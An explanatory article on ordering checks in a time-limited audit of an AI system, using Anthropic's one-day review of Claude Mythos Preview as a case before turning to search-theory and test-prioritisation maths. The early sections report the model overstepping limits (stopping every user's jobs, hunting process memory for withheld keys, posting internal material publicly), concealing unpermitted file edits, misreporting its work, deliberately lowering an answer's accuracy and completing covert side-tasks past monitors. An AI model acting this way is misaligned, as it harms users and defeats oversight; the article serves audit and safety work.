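# How to order the checks in a time-limited audit of an AI system

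## What does an auditor have to decide, and how little time is there?

An audit of an AI system is a search for faults that the system's developer has not noticed or has not disclosed. The auditor may work for the developer, a government institute or an independent organisation. The system is now usually a large language model, a program that produces text (and increasingly takes actions on a computer) by calculating with billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the program will behave in every situation, so the auditor has to test it, and there is always more to test than time allows. The auditor therefore has to decide what to examine first, what to examine next, and what to leave until last, knowing that the deadline may arrive before those final checks are done.

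### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, ran such an audit in early 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model and its tests, later gave an account of the audit, including what it missed. Until then, Anthropic's staff could start using a new version of a model as soon as evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. They use the models in tools such as Claude Code, where a model runs commands and edits files on real machines, so a badly behaved model could do a good deal of damage. Because Mythos Preview had become so much more capable during training, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group.

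A team from alignment, interpretability and security used the window to run about a dozen light assessments in parallel. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which a second AI model plays the user, makes up tool results and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. The team also ran a variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test. Other assessments measured the model's skill at evading safeguards, tested for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities), and measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing down readable reasoning. The team replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make it up) or the company's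 root cryptographic keys. The team used all the results to make one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

The recommendation was to proceed. Anthropic reports that the team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning unwanted ends of its own that it worked toward steadily. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at finishing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it tended to misrepresent its own work by inventing steps it had not carried out or handing in proofs it knew to be wrong. It went into internal use on February 24.

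The most serious incidents came to light afterwards. When a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job, it also stopped every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions searched the memory of running processes for passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in several cases found them. One posted internal technical material on a public web page, which its user had not intended. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one, and admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first started using them.

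A dozen assessments missed this, and Anthropic's explanation is largely about time. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long working sessions, the kind that worried the company most. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so a team needs a great many transcripts to see one. Because access was restricted to a small group, the model did not encounter the variety of work it would later be given. With only one day, the team focused on the most blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that the team should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier version of the model, to fix technical faults before the audit began.

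Calling the review a failure would be a little unfair, because Anthropic meant it as a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute risks, and its answer to that narrow question seems to have held. Anthropic attributes the later incidents to reckless ways of finishing a user's task, not to a hidden goal. Still, the day's checks focused more on places where a dramatic failure would have shown, and the problems were elsewhere. It is hard to say whether a better order would have found them within 24 hours, and some of these behaviours were so rare that perhaps no order would have.

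Anthropic wrote that it would repeat the exercise for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the real coding tools. It isn't obvious from its later publications whether it has. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, has no separate entry for a review before internal use. That is weak evidence of a change, since the company could run the check without giving it a heading. Anthropic did continue to monitor early internal use, and found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. The monitoring also found at least one case in which several copies working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources.

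### How long outside evaluators get

Anthropic set its own deadline, but outside evaluators mostly take whatever time a developer offers them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports offers ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week.

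Other companies have given at least one evaluator more time. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a November 2025 comparison of developers, lists the longest unbroken access that any one evaluator had before a release. It was between two and three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, between three and five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for xAI's Grok-4. Other evaluators may have had less time, and the figures rely heavily on the companies' answers to the institute's survey. The comparison lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

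Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. Such evaluators can use existing tools and public benchmarks, but usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one or re-run a test that broke. The outside testing of Mythos 5 fits that description. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities by running what it described as a minimal set of tasks, 38 of its hardest software problems, but could not establish that bound. In its report, which Anthropic excerpts, METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects of several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

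Longer access also has drawbacks. It can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test a different version from the one released.

The closest thing to an official figure is "at least 20 business days", which comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Appendix 3.4 of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate to the risk and the method. The appendix gives the 20-day figure as an example of what is appropriate for most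 systemic risks and most testing methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the same commitment to independent outside evaluators.

The 20 days illustrate what will usually be appropriate, and some risks or methods may call for less or more. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the text. Appendix 3 also governs only the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. The European Commission's text waives it for lighter evaluations earlier in a model's life, and a one-day review before internal use looks more like one of those. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

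Twenty business days is about 160 working hours for one person. Anthropic says the full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview drew on many hundreds of hours of expert time. Even an outside team that gets the Code's full period has to choose what to leave out.

### What the auditor is looking for

A hidden problem is a tendency or ability that the model's developer or users would object to but have not seen in ordinary use or routine tests. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview got the exact answer to an estimation question by a method the task prohibited, then worked the problem anyway, reasoning that its final answer should not be too accurate. In another case, an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than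 one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A hidden problem can also be put there deliberately, as with a backdoor, where someone has trained the model to behave differently only when a particular phrase or date appears in its input.

Problems like these can stay hidden because nobody has put the model in a situation that would reveal them. They are harder to deal with when someone, or the model itself, is concealing them.

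Auditors can run two broad kinds of check, behavioural and internal. A behavioural check uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The auditor sends messages, reads the replies and watches what the model does with any tools it has. The replay of a week's coding requests was one example. An internal check reads or changes the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. When Anthropic's researchers examined the activations from the cover-up episodes, they found patterns that they associate with concealment and with avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. A single check can combine both kinds, as did the variant of the behavioural audit that altered the activations to suppress the model's suspicion of being in a test and then looked at its behaviour.

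Evaluators often call behavioural checks black-box and internal checks white-box. Charnock and colleagues add a grey-box class between them for limited access, such as access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. The class of access matters to planning because it limits which checks an auditor can run, however useful a check would be for the time it takes.

### Three numbers for every check

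To choose an order, an auditor has to divide the audit into suspicions and checks. A suspicion is one place or form in which the hidden problem might exist, such as "the model covers up broken rules in long coding sessions". A check is one unit of audit work that takes a known amount of time, such as running a set of test conversations or inspecting some internal features. Every rule for ordering checks uses the same three quantities.

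The prior, *p*, is the probability that the auditor assigns to a suspicion before the audit begins. The detection probability, *q*, is the chance that a check reveals a problem if the problem exists. The duration, *t*, is how long the check takes, including the time to read its results. Reading time is easy to underestimate, because an automated test can produce ten thousand transcripts overnight and somebody still has to decide which of the alarms are real.

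Of the three, *q* is perhaps the easiest to overestimate. Suppose that a behaviour shows up in a fraction *r* of sessions, that sessions are independent, and that the auditor will recognise the behaviour on sight. A check of *n* sessions then finds it with probability

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

In the main assessment of Mythos Preview the automated behavioural audit ran to 2,300 sessions, which sounds like a lot. For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 sessions, it gives a *q* of about 0.2. For one that appears once in a million, *q* is about 0.002. (Auditors can do better than this by writing scenarios that tempt the model, which raises *r* well above its rate in ordinary use. But that only works if they have guessed what the temptation is.)

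Anthropic's explanation of what its one-day review missed translates fairly directly into these terms. Rare behaviour means a low *q* for any number of transcripts a team can collect in a day, and long sessions mean a high *t*. The pull toward blatant failures is harder to classify, because either the team gave the subtler suspicions a low *p*, or it thought them likely enough but their *t* was too high.

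In a hypothetical example, an auditor has four suspicions about a model and one check for each, and the four checks together take 24 hours.

| | Suspicion | Check | *p* | *q* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model covers up broken rules in long coding sessions | Run long simulated sessions and read them (behavioural) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 12 hours |
| B | It underperforms on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities | Compare its scores under different instructions (behavioural) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 6 hours |
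| C | It has a backdoor | Inspect a set of internal features (internal) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 hours |
| D | It favours its developer's products when users ask for a comparison | Run test conversations (behavioural) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 hours |

Multiplying *p* by *q* gives the chance that a check will find the problem, since the problem has to be there and the check has to reveal it. For A that is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. For B it is 0.30 × 0.80, which is also 0.24, but B takes half as long. An auditor who starts with the most likely suspicion would still begin with A and spend the first 12 hours on it.

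The four priors add up to 1 because the example assumes that exactly one problem exists and that it is one of these four. This keeps the arithmetic simple because the search ends as soon as any check succeeds. But many real models have more than one problem. The review of Mythos Preview turned up several worrying tendencies in a single day, and more later. A model may also have no hidden problem, in which case the auditor has to decide how much evidence a fruitless search provides.

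## What should "finding it early" mean?

An auditor who wants to find a problem early may want to find it quickly on average or to find it before a fixed date. A plan that works well for one goal can do noticeably worse at the other.

The difference is easiest to see when each check is certain to reveal its problem if the problem is there (so *q* is 1 throughout). In another example with invented figures, a second auditor also has four suspicions and 24 hours of checks, and exactly one of the suspicions is true.

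| | Suspicion | Check | *p* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model cheats on long coding tasks | Run long coding tasks and read the transcripts (behavioural) | 0.40 | 10 hours |
| B | It favours one party in a narrow context | Run test conversations in that context (behavioural) | 0.25 | 4 hours |
| C | It agrees with users' errors | Put mistaken claims to it (behavioural) | 0.20 | 2 hours |
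| D | It behaves differently when a trigger appears | Search its internal features (internal) | 0.15 | 8 hours |

### The average time

Write *f* for the hour at which a check ends, counting from the start of the audit, and *T* for the hour at which the auditor finds the problem. The expected time to detection weights each finishing hour by the prior of its suspicion:

E[*T*] = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ.

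In the order C-B-A-D, the checks end at hours 2, 6, 16 and 24, so the expected time is 0.20 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.40 × 16 + 0.15 × 24 = 11.9 hours. Ordering the checks by probability alone gives A-B-C-D, which has an expected time of 14.3 hours because the long check on A delays the checks on B and C. The 11.9 hours is the lowest expected time of all 24 possible orders, and an auditor gets it by always running the remaining check with the highest probability per hour.

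The same number is also the area under a curve that plots the chance that the auditor has not yet found the problem against time in hours. For C-B-A-D, the curve stays at 1 for two hours, at 0.80 for the next four, at 0.55 for the next ten, and at 0.15 for the last eight, then falls to zero. The area is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.15 = 11.9.

This is no coincidence. Think of each suspicion as a horizontal strip, as tall as its prior and as long as the wait until its check ends. Stack the strips with the shortest on top and they fill exactly the region under the curve. Adding up the strips gives the weighted sum, and adding up the vertical slices gives the area. The general statement, which Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, gives for searches at sea, is

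E[*T*] = ∫ P(*T* > *h*) d*h*,

where *h* runs over all the hours from zero upward. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) shades the same region on a graph for a searcher who opens boxes one at a time.

In the picture, nearly half of the 11.9 hours comes from the block in which the auditor is working on A, with a 0.55 chance that the problem has not yet been found. No actual audit takes 11.9 hours. This one ends at hour 2, 6, 16 or 24, and more than half the time it lasts at least 16 hours.

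One good reason to care about the average detection time anyway is that harm may build up until the problem is found. *ASAR* (Mugford and Gammell, 2025) plans search-and-rescue flights to minimise average detection time because a missing person's chance of survival falls over time.

The other reason is that the auditor may not know when the audit will stop. *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation* (Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn, 2025) describes ordering software tests as a way to get the most from testing that may halt at an arbitrary point. If the audit is equally likely to stop at any time between 0 and 24 hours, the chance of finding the problem before it stops is 1 − E[*T*]/24. This is 0.50 for C-B-A-D and 0.40 for A-B-C-D, so the order with the lower average is also the better choice when the deadline is unknown.

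### A known deadline

With a known deadline *d*, the auditor can simply ask for the chance of success by then. This is the sum of the priors of all the suspicions whose checks end in time:

P(*T* ≤ *d*) = the sum of *p* over all checks with *f* ≤ *d*.

Suppose the deadline is at 12 hours and an unfinished check finds nothing. With the order C-B-A-D, the audit has completed C and B by then and is six hours into A, so the chance of having found the problem is 0.45. Moving A ahead of B gives C-A-B-D. The audit then completes C and A at exactly 12 hours, and the chance is 0.60.

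| Order | Checks end at hours | Average time to detection | Found by hour 12 | Suspicions examined by hour 12 | By hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-B-A-D | 2, 6, 16, 24 | 11.9 hours | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C-A-B-D | 2, 12, 16, 24 | 12.8 hours | 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A-B-C-D | 10, 14, 16, 24 | 14.3 hours | 0.40 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

So the order that is fastest on average is not the best order for a 12-hour deadline. C-A-B-D takes 0.9 hours longer on average but has a 15 percentage point higher chance of success by hour 12, which looks like a good trade for anyone who has to stop then.

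The ranking also depends a lot on the exact deadline. At 14 hours, A-B-C-D is best, at 0.65, because A and B together take 14 hours, even though it is the worst of the three orders on average. At 16 hours, all three orders have covered A, B and C, so they tie at 0.85.

With a fixed deadline, the auditor wants the set of checks that fits into the available time and has the highest total probability of finding the fault. The order of the checks within that set does not affect the chance of success. This is the 0/1 knapsack problem, in which each item is either packed whole or left out. *Time-aware test suite prioritization* applies knapsack methods to software tests with a strict time limit, but it scores tests by the program requirements they cover rather than by their probability of finding a fault.

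The auditor can run the checks within the set in any order, so they can choose an order that lowers the average time. A-C-B-D also reaches 0.60 by hour 12, but its average is 14.0 hours, so the auditor has no reason to prefer it to C-A-B-D.

Search theorists call a plan uniformly optimal if it is best at every moment. Hong notes that such a plan does not always exist, and there isn't one here. The best order for a two-hour deadline has to begin with C, since nothing else finishes in time, but the best order for a four-hour deadline has to begin with B, which has a prior of 0.25 compared with 0.20 for C.

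Hong also gives conditions under which a uniformly optimal plan exists, and they help explain the conflict. When a search covers a finite number of places, such a plan exists if the chance of detection in each place rises smoothly with the effort spent there, and each further hour adds no more than the hour before it. An all-or-nothing check doesn't meet these conditions, because the first nine hours on A add nothing to the chance of detection and the tenth adds all of it.

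Suppose instead that the check on A consists of many separate coding tasks, that the auditor reads each transcript as it arrives, and that the chance of having exposed the cheating grows in proportion to the time spent. Under C-B-A-D, the auditor has spent six hours on A by the deadline, so the chance of success becomes 0.45 + 0.40 × 6/10 = 0.69, compared with 0.60 under C-A-B-D. If the chance of success grows in proportion to time for all four checks, C-B-A-D is best at every deadline.

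An auditor can often arrange this, at least partly, by splitting a long check into pieces and reading the results as they come in. This is harder with a search of the internals that needs hours of preparation before it produces any results. "Best at every moment" still means best according to the auditor's priors. Hong distinguishes this subjective chance of detection from the true one, which depends on where the target actually is.

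Averaging the search time only up to the deadline does not resolve the conflict. Mugford and Gammell, who work with searches of limited length, minimise the area under the "not yet found" curve up to the end of the search. In the audit, this area is the average time until the auditor either finds the problem or runs out of time. Up to hour 12 it is 8.5 hours for C-B-A-D and 10.0 for C-A-B-D, so this measure still favours C-B-A-D, even though that order is less likely to find anything before the deadline.

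### Coverage and severity

In this audit, coverage is the number of suspicions examined by hour *h*, divided by the number on the list. It does not take the priors into account. Every order reaches 100% after 24 hours, so final coverage is no help in choosing between them. Mugford and Gammell point out that common measures of how much information a robot gathers along its route also do not depend on the order of its stops.

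Coverage can depend on the order of the checks if an auditor gives credit for achieving it quickly. *Using coverage effectiveness to evaluate test suite prioritizations* proposes such a measure for software tests. It uses the tests' running times and doesn't require anyone to plant faults in the program or know where the faults are. But in the example, running the shortest checks first, C-B-D-A, covers the suspicions fastest while leaving the most likely one until last, and the average detection time is 13.6 hours.

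Whether more coverage means more faults found depends a lot on what the auditor counts. Some testers of neural networks measure how thoroughly a set of inputs activates the network's internal states. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found no correlation between such measures and finding faults. These measures are very different from an expert's list of suspicions, so the result doesn't show that coverage is a poor measure in general. It does suggest that auditors should have some reason to expect problems in the places they count.

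The objectives so far treat all problems as equally bad. To change that, the auditor gives each suspicion a severity *s* and uses *p* × *s* wherever the formulas have *p*. The severity-weighted time to detection is then

*p*₁*s*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ*f*ₙ,

and the deadline version adds up *p* × *s* over the checks that finish in time.

Suppose agreeing with users' errors has a severity of 1, favouring one party 2, cheating on coding tasks 3, and the trigger-dependent behaviour 10. Multiplying probability by severity gives 1.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 1.5 for D, for a total of 3.4. With 12 hours available, the best choice is now D and B, which together account for 2.0 of that total, compared with 1.4 for C and A. However, D and B have only a 0.40 probability of finding the problem, compared with 0.60 for C and A.

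This result depends almost entirely on the severities. If the auditor rates the trigger-dependent behaviour at 5 instead of 10, D and B capture only 1.25, and C and A are the best choice again. Nobody can measure severity very precisely on such a scale, so an auditor who uses these weights should try a few plausible values and worry if the plan changes.

### How software testers score an order

Software engineers have a standard score for how early an ordered set of tests finds faults, called APFD, for "average percentage of faults detected". They developed it for regression testing, in which a team re-runs old tests after changing a program. For *n* tests and *m* known faults, with TF as the position of the first test that reveals a given fault,

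APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (*n* × *m*) + 1 / (2*n*).

A higher score means earlier detection. Researchers still use this measure for machine-learning systems. *RiskBlend* (2026) scores how early an ordered test set exposes faults that appear when a model is updated. Li and colleagues rank the inputs that a neural network is likely to misclassify. They also test their method on choosing a limited number of inputs to label, which is closer to the deadline objective.

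Suppose researchers have trained a test model to have two of the four problems, A and C. In both the order C-B-A-D and the order A-B-C-D, the checks that reveal these problems are in positions 1 and 3, so APFD is 1 − 4/8 + 1/8 = 0.625. But the first discovery comes after two hours with C-B-A-D and after ten hours with A-B-C-D.

Elbaum and Malishevsky (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, dealt with this fault in the measure, explaining that APFD applied only where all tests cost the same and all faults are equally severe. The cost-weighted form, APFDc, counts time instead of positions and can weight each fault by its severity. The usual formula is long, but with equal severities it simplifies to

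APFDc = 1 − *M*/*H*,

where *H* is the total length of all the checks and *M* is the average, over the faults, of the hour halfway through the check that reveals each one. For C-B-A-D those halfway points are hours 1 and 11, so *M* is 6 and APFDc is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. For A-B-C-D they are hours 5 and 15, and the score is 0.58.

APFDc is therefore the average time to detection, scaled to the length of the audit and reversed so that higher is better. If the auditor replaces the known faults with the priors, APFDc ranks the possible orders exactly as E[*T*] does. Neither measure accounts for deadlines.

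Ignoring how long tests take to run can change which ordering method looks best. *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) scored eight ordering methods on 58 Java programs. APFD and APFDc tended to agree when the methods ordered whole classes of tests, but not when they ordered individual tests. For individual tests, two methods that needed data from running the program scored highest on APFD, while a method that only reads the code had the best average APFDc. The differences in APFDc were not statistically significant after allowing for differences between programs, so the study is better evidence that the measures disagree than that any one method is best.

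*Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues, 2021) lists further defects of the whole family of scores. APFD assumes that the tester runs every test and finds every fault, which an audit with a deadline cannot guarantee. A variant called NAPFD corrects for the share of faults found. The scores are also unstable when there are few faults. With four checks and one planted problem, APFD can only be 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 or 0.125, so moving the check that finds the problem by one place changes the score by 0.25.

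APFD is undefined when there are no faults. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) describes earlier work that gave a perfect score of 1 to test runs in which nothing failed and included them in the average, which makes a method look better the more such runs there are.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as one fault. *Scalable and Accurate Test Case Prioritization in Continuous Integration Contexts* (2021) treats each failed test as a separate fault because it lacked records linking failures to their causes. An audit that did this could count one flaw that appears in ten checks as ten discoveries.

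These defects matter less if auditors use APFDc to compare ways of ordering checks on test models with several known, planted problems, which it does well. It can't score the audit of a new model, because nobody knows where that model's problems are.

### Matching the objective to the decision

When a developer has to decide on a set date whether to release a model, the natural objective is detection by that deadline. If some of the suspected problems would be much worse than others, the objective should weight them by severity. Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos Preview, which focused on the most acute risks, seems to have worked roughly like this.

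The deadline for finding a problem is earlier than the release, though, because someone has to confirm the finding and decide what to do about it. If that takes four hours, an auditor with 16 hours has 12 to find problems. This matters in the example because the three orders tie at 16 hours but differ by up to 20 percentage points at 12.

In a rolling review, people are already using the model while the auditors work, as Anthropic's staff were after the 24 hours had passed, so each hour of delay exposes them to the problem for another hour. Average time to detection measures that exposure directly, and weighting it by severity gives something like expected harm. The average is also sensible for an outside evaluator whose access may end without much warning.

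Coverage belongs in a compliance report, because its readers usually want to know whether the auditor examined each risk on an agreed list and care little about the order. But under this measure, a weak check counts as much as a strong one. In the earlier example, with detection probabilities between 0.60 and 0.90, an auditor who ran all four checks could truthfully report complete coverage and still have a 0.31 probability of having missed the problem.

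## In what order should separate checks be run?

When each check addresses one suspicion, the auditor can minimize the average time to detection by dividing each check's chance of finding the problem by the hours it takes, then running the checks from the highest ratio to the lowest. In the audit with the ten-hour coding check, this ratio rule gives C-B-A-D, the order with the 11.9-hour average. The rule needs changes when one check can reveal several problems, or when an opponent has chosen where to put the problem.

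### Why the ratio rule works

Suppose that every check is certain to reveal its problem if the problem is there, so the ratio is just *p*/*t*. Take any order, and pick two checks in it that run one after the other. Call them 1 and 2, and let check 1 start at hour *h*. Together they contribute

*p*₁(*h* + *t*₁) + *p*₂(*h* + *t*₁ + *t*₂)

to the average time to detection. If the auditor swaps them, they contribute

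*p*₂(*h* + *t*₂) + *p*₁(*h* + *t*₁ + *t*₂).

Every other check still ends when it did before, so the swap changes the average only through these two. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the swap saves

*p*₂*t*₁ − *p*₁*t*₂

hours. Check 2 now ends *t*₁ hours sooner, which matters with probability *p*₂, and check 1 ends *t*₂ hours later, which matters with probability *p*₁. The saving is positive exactly when *p*₂/*t*₂ is greater than *p*₁/*t*₁.

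If an order isn't sorted from highest ratio to lowest, some check comes immediately before one with a higher ratio. Swapping those two checks lowers the average, so the order wasn't the best. There are finitely many orders, so a best one exists, and it must be sorted by ratio. Sorted orders can differ only in how they arrange tied checks, and swapping tied neighbours doesn't change the average, so all sorted orders have the same average.

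The auditor who started with A-B-C-D, which takes 14.3 hours on average, can reach the best order in three swaps. Moving B ahead of A saves 0.25 × 10 − 0.40 × 4 = 0.9 hours. Moving C ahead of A then saves 1.2 hours, and moving C ahead of B saves 0.3, which brings the average down to 11.9 hours.

Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single‐stage production*, found this rule for jobs waiting for one machine, where each job has a processing time and a weight that measures how much its delay matters. Richard Bellman set the search version as an exercise in his 1957 textbook *Dynamic Programming*, as Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh (2016) note in *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling*. The two problems are the same once the prior replaces the weight. The swapping proof above follows the one in *Elements of Scheduling* by Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues (2020). Smith's weights can stand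 for anything, so an auditor who cares about severity can use *p* × *s*/*t* without changing the proof.

Lawler and colleagues also state that the scheduler gains nothing by leaving the machine idle or by interrupting one job to start another, even if the first job can be resumed without penalty. An auditor halfway through an all-or-nothing check should therefore finish it, unless the estimates have changed.

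If the auditor reads transcripts as they arrive, the problem will on average turn up about halfway through the check that reveals it. For each check, this cuts the average time by half of *p* × *t*, whatever the order. So the best order stays the same, and in the example its average falls by 3.3 hours to 8.6 hours.

The ratio rule doesn't depend on the example's assumption that exactly one of the four suspicions is true. Lawler and colleagues describe an inspector who tests the parts of a machine one at a time and stops at the first failure. Each part may be faulty independently of the others, and all may be sound. Let *f* be the chance that a check finds something. Running check 1 and then check 2 takes *t*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*t*₂ hours on average, because the inspector needs the second check only if the first finds nothing. The opposite order takes *t*₂ + (1 − *f*₂)*t*₁. The first figure is lower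 when *f*₁/*t*₁ is higher than *f*₂/*t*₂, so the rule still holds. An auditor who wants to keep going after the first discovery, and to find each problem as early as possible on average, gets the same order because the average finishing times add up.

The proof assumes a single queue of work. The team that reviewed Claude Mythos Preview ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, and dividing checks among several testers is a harder problem. Even dividing them so that the last one ends as early as possible is NP-hard, according to *Elements of Scheduling*, so no known method is fast in every case. Often, though, the tests run in parallel but one or two people read all the results. The queue is then the results waiting to be read, so it makes sense to count mostly reading time in *t*.

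### Checks that can miss the problem

Most checks of an AI system can miss a problem that is there. If the auditor will run each check only once, the chance of finding a problem is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the problem exists and *q* is the chance that the check detects it if it does. The ratio for ordering the checks then becomes *pq*/*t*, where *t* is the time the check takes. But an auditor whose check found nothing may want to run it again, and repeat checks then compete for time with first checks for other suspected problems.

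Suppose that each look at a suspicion has the same chance *q* of revealing the problem if it is there, whatever happened on earlier looks. For look number *m* to be the one that finds it, the problem must be there, the *m* − 1 earlier looks must all have missed it, and this one must succeed. Dividing the chance of all that by the time of one look gives the index

*p*(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻¹*q* / *t*.

The auditor always runs the look with the highest index next. According to Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, David Blackwell was the first to solve this problem, and another author reported his work in 1964. Black (1965) reached the same answer independently in *Discrete Sequential Search*, with a proof that needs little more than a drawing.

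Black plots the probability of having found the target against the time spent. Each look adds a step whose width is the time the look takes and whose height is the probability that the target is found on that look. The average search time is the area between the steps and the line at probability 1. This is the area under the earlier "not yet found" curve, turned upside down.

If we draw a diagonal across each step, from its lower left corner to its upper right, the diagonals join into one rising line. This line divides the area into the triangles between the line and the steps, and the region above the line. Reordering the looks moves the triangles but doesn't change their sizes, so only the region above the line can vary in area. That region is smallest when the diagonals run from steepest to shallowest, because the line then climbs as fast as possible from the start. The index is the slope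 of a diagonal, which is its height divided by its width.

One thing could still go wrong. Sorting the triangles by slope might put the third look at a suspicion before the second, which makes no sense. It can't happen here because each look at a suspicion has a lower index than the one before it. (Black's searcher never gives up, so every region gets infinitely many looks. An auditor with a finite list of looks can use the same drawing, cut off where the list ends.)

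In the running example, suppose the checks on A and C each have only a 50% chance of revealing their problem, and the checks on B and D are more reliable. These figures are invented, like the others.

| | Suspicion | *p* | *q* | *t* | First look | Second look | Third look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheats on long coding tasks | 0.40 | 0.5 | 10 hours | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| B | Favours one party | 0.25 | 0.8 | 4 hours | 0.0500 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
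| C | Agrees with users' errors | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| D | Reacts to a trigger | 0.15 | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.0169 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 |

B and C tie for the highest index, so the auditor can start with either. A second look at C has the next-highest index, 0.0250. The auditor then checks A, even though it is the most likely of the four suspicions, and finally D. If the auditor starts with C, these five looks end at hours 2, 6, 8, 18 and 26.

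By the swapping formula, going back to C before trying A saves only 10 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.1 hours on average, or six minutes. The large gains come from not starting with A. An auditor with a practical reason to start the coding tasks sooner would lose almost nothing by doing so.

An equivalent but more intuitive rule is to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each look that finds nothing, then run the look with the highest current chance of success per hour. In the example, once the first looks at B and C have found nothing, the probabilities are about 0.57 for A, 0.21 for D, 0.14 for C and 0.07 for B. Another look at C still ranks above a look at A, even though A is four times as likely, because the look at C has a 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 chance of success and takes two hours. That is about 0.036 per hour, compared with 0.029 for A. These hourly figures are the indices from the table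 divided by 0.70, the probability that the first two looks would find nothing. Dividing every index by the same number does not change the ranking, so an auditor can write down the whole order in advance.

Black's formula also determines how often to return to each suspicion. Each miss halves the index of A or C, but cuts B's to a fifth and D's to a tenth, so a reliable check that has found nothing doesn't need repeating for a while. In a very long audit, the auditor would look at A and C equally often, at B a little less than half as often, and at D a little less than a third as often. The priors and durations affect when the auditor first looks at a suspicion, but in the long run only *q* affects how often the auditor returns to it.

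### When repeated checks share a blind spot

The table is based on the assumption that a second look at C is as good as the first, which is probably its weakest assumption. If the auditor tests C with mistaken scientific claims, but the model agrees with users' errors only when they talk about their own writing, testing another hundred scientific claims will also miss the problem. Similarly, in the Mythos Preview review, more runs of the automated auditor would not have fixed its trouble with very long working sessions.

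The search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, shows how much time a shared blind spot can waste. The plane carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that emits sound once it touches water. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) report in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. The French investigators then used sonar to search an area the ships had not covered, and in 2010 they searched another area, both without success. In 2011 a new search, guided by a probability map from Stone's team, found the wreck within a week.

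It turned out that the ships had passed over the right place in 2009. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, writes that the ships would very probably have heard the beacons if they had been working. Two ships listened for a month, but every chance they had of finding the wreck this way depended on at least one of the two beacons giving off a signal, so the chances were not independent.

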